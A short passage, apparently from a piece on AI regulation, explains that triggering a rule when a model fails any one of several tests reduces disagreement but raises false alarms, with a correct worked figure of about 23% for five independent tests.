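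A regulator can reduce that disagreement by applying the rule as soon as a model crosses the threshold on any one of several tests, so that nobody has to weight the tests against one another. This makes false alarms more common. If each of five tests wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag it about 23% of the time. Raising the thresholds lowers that figure, but the regulator will then miss more of the models that are dangerous.
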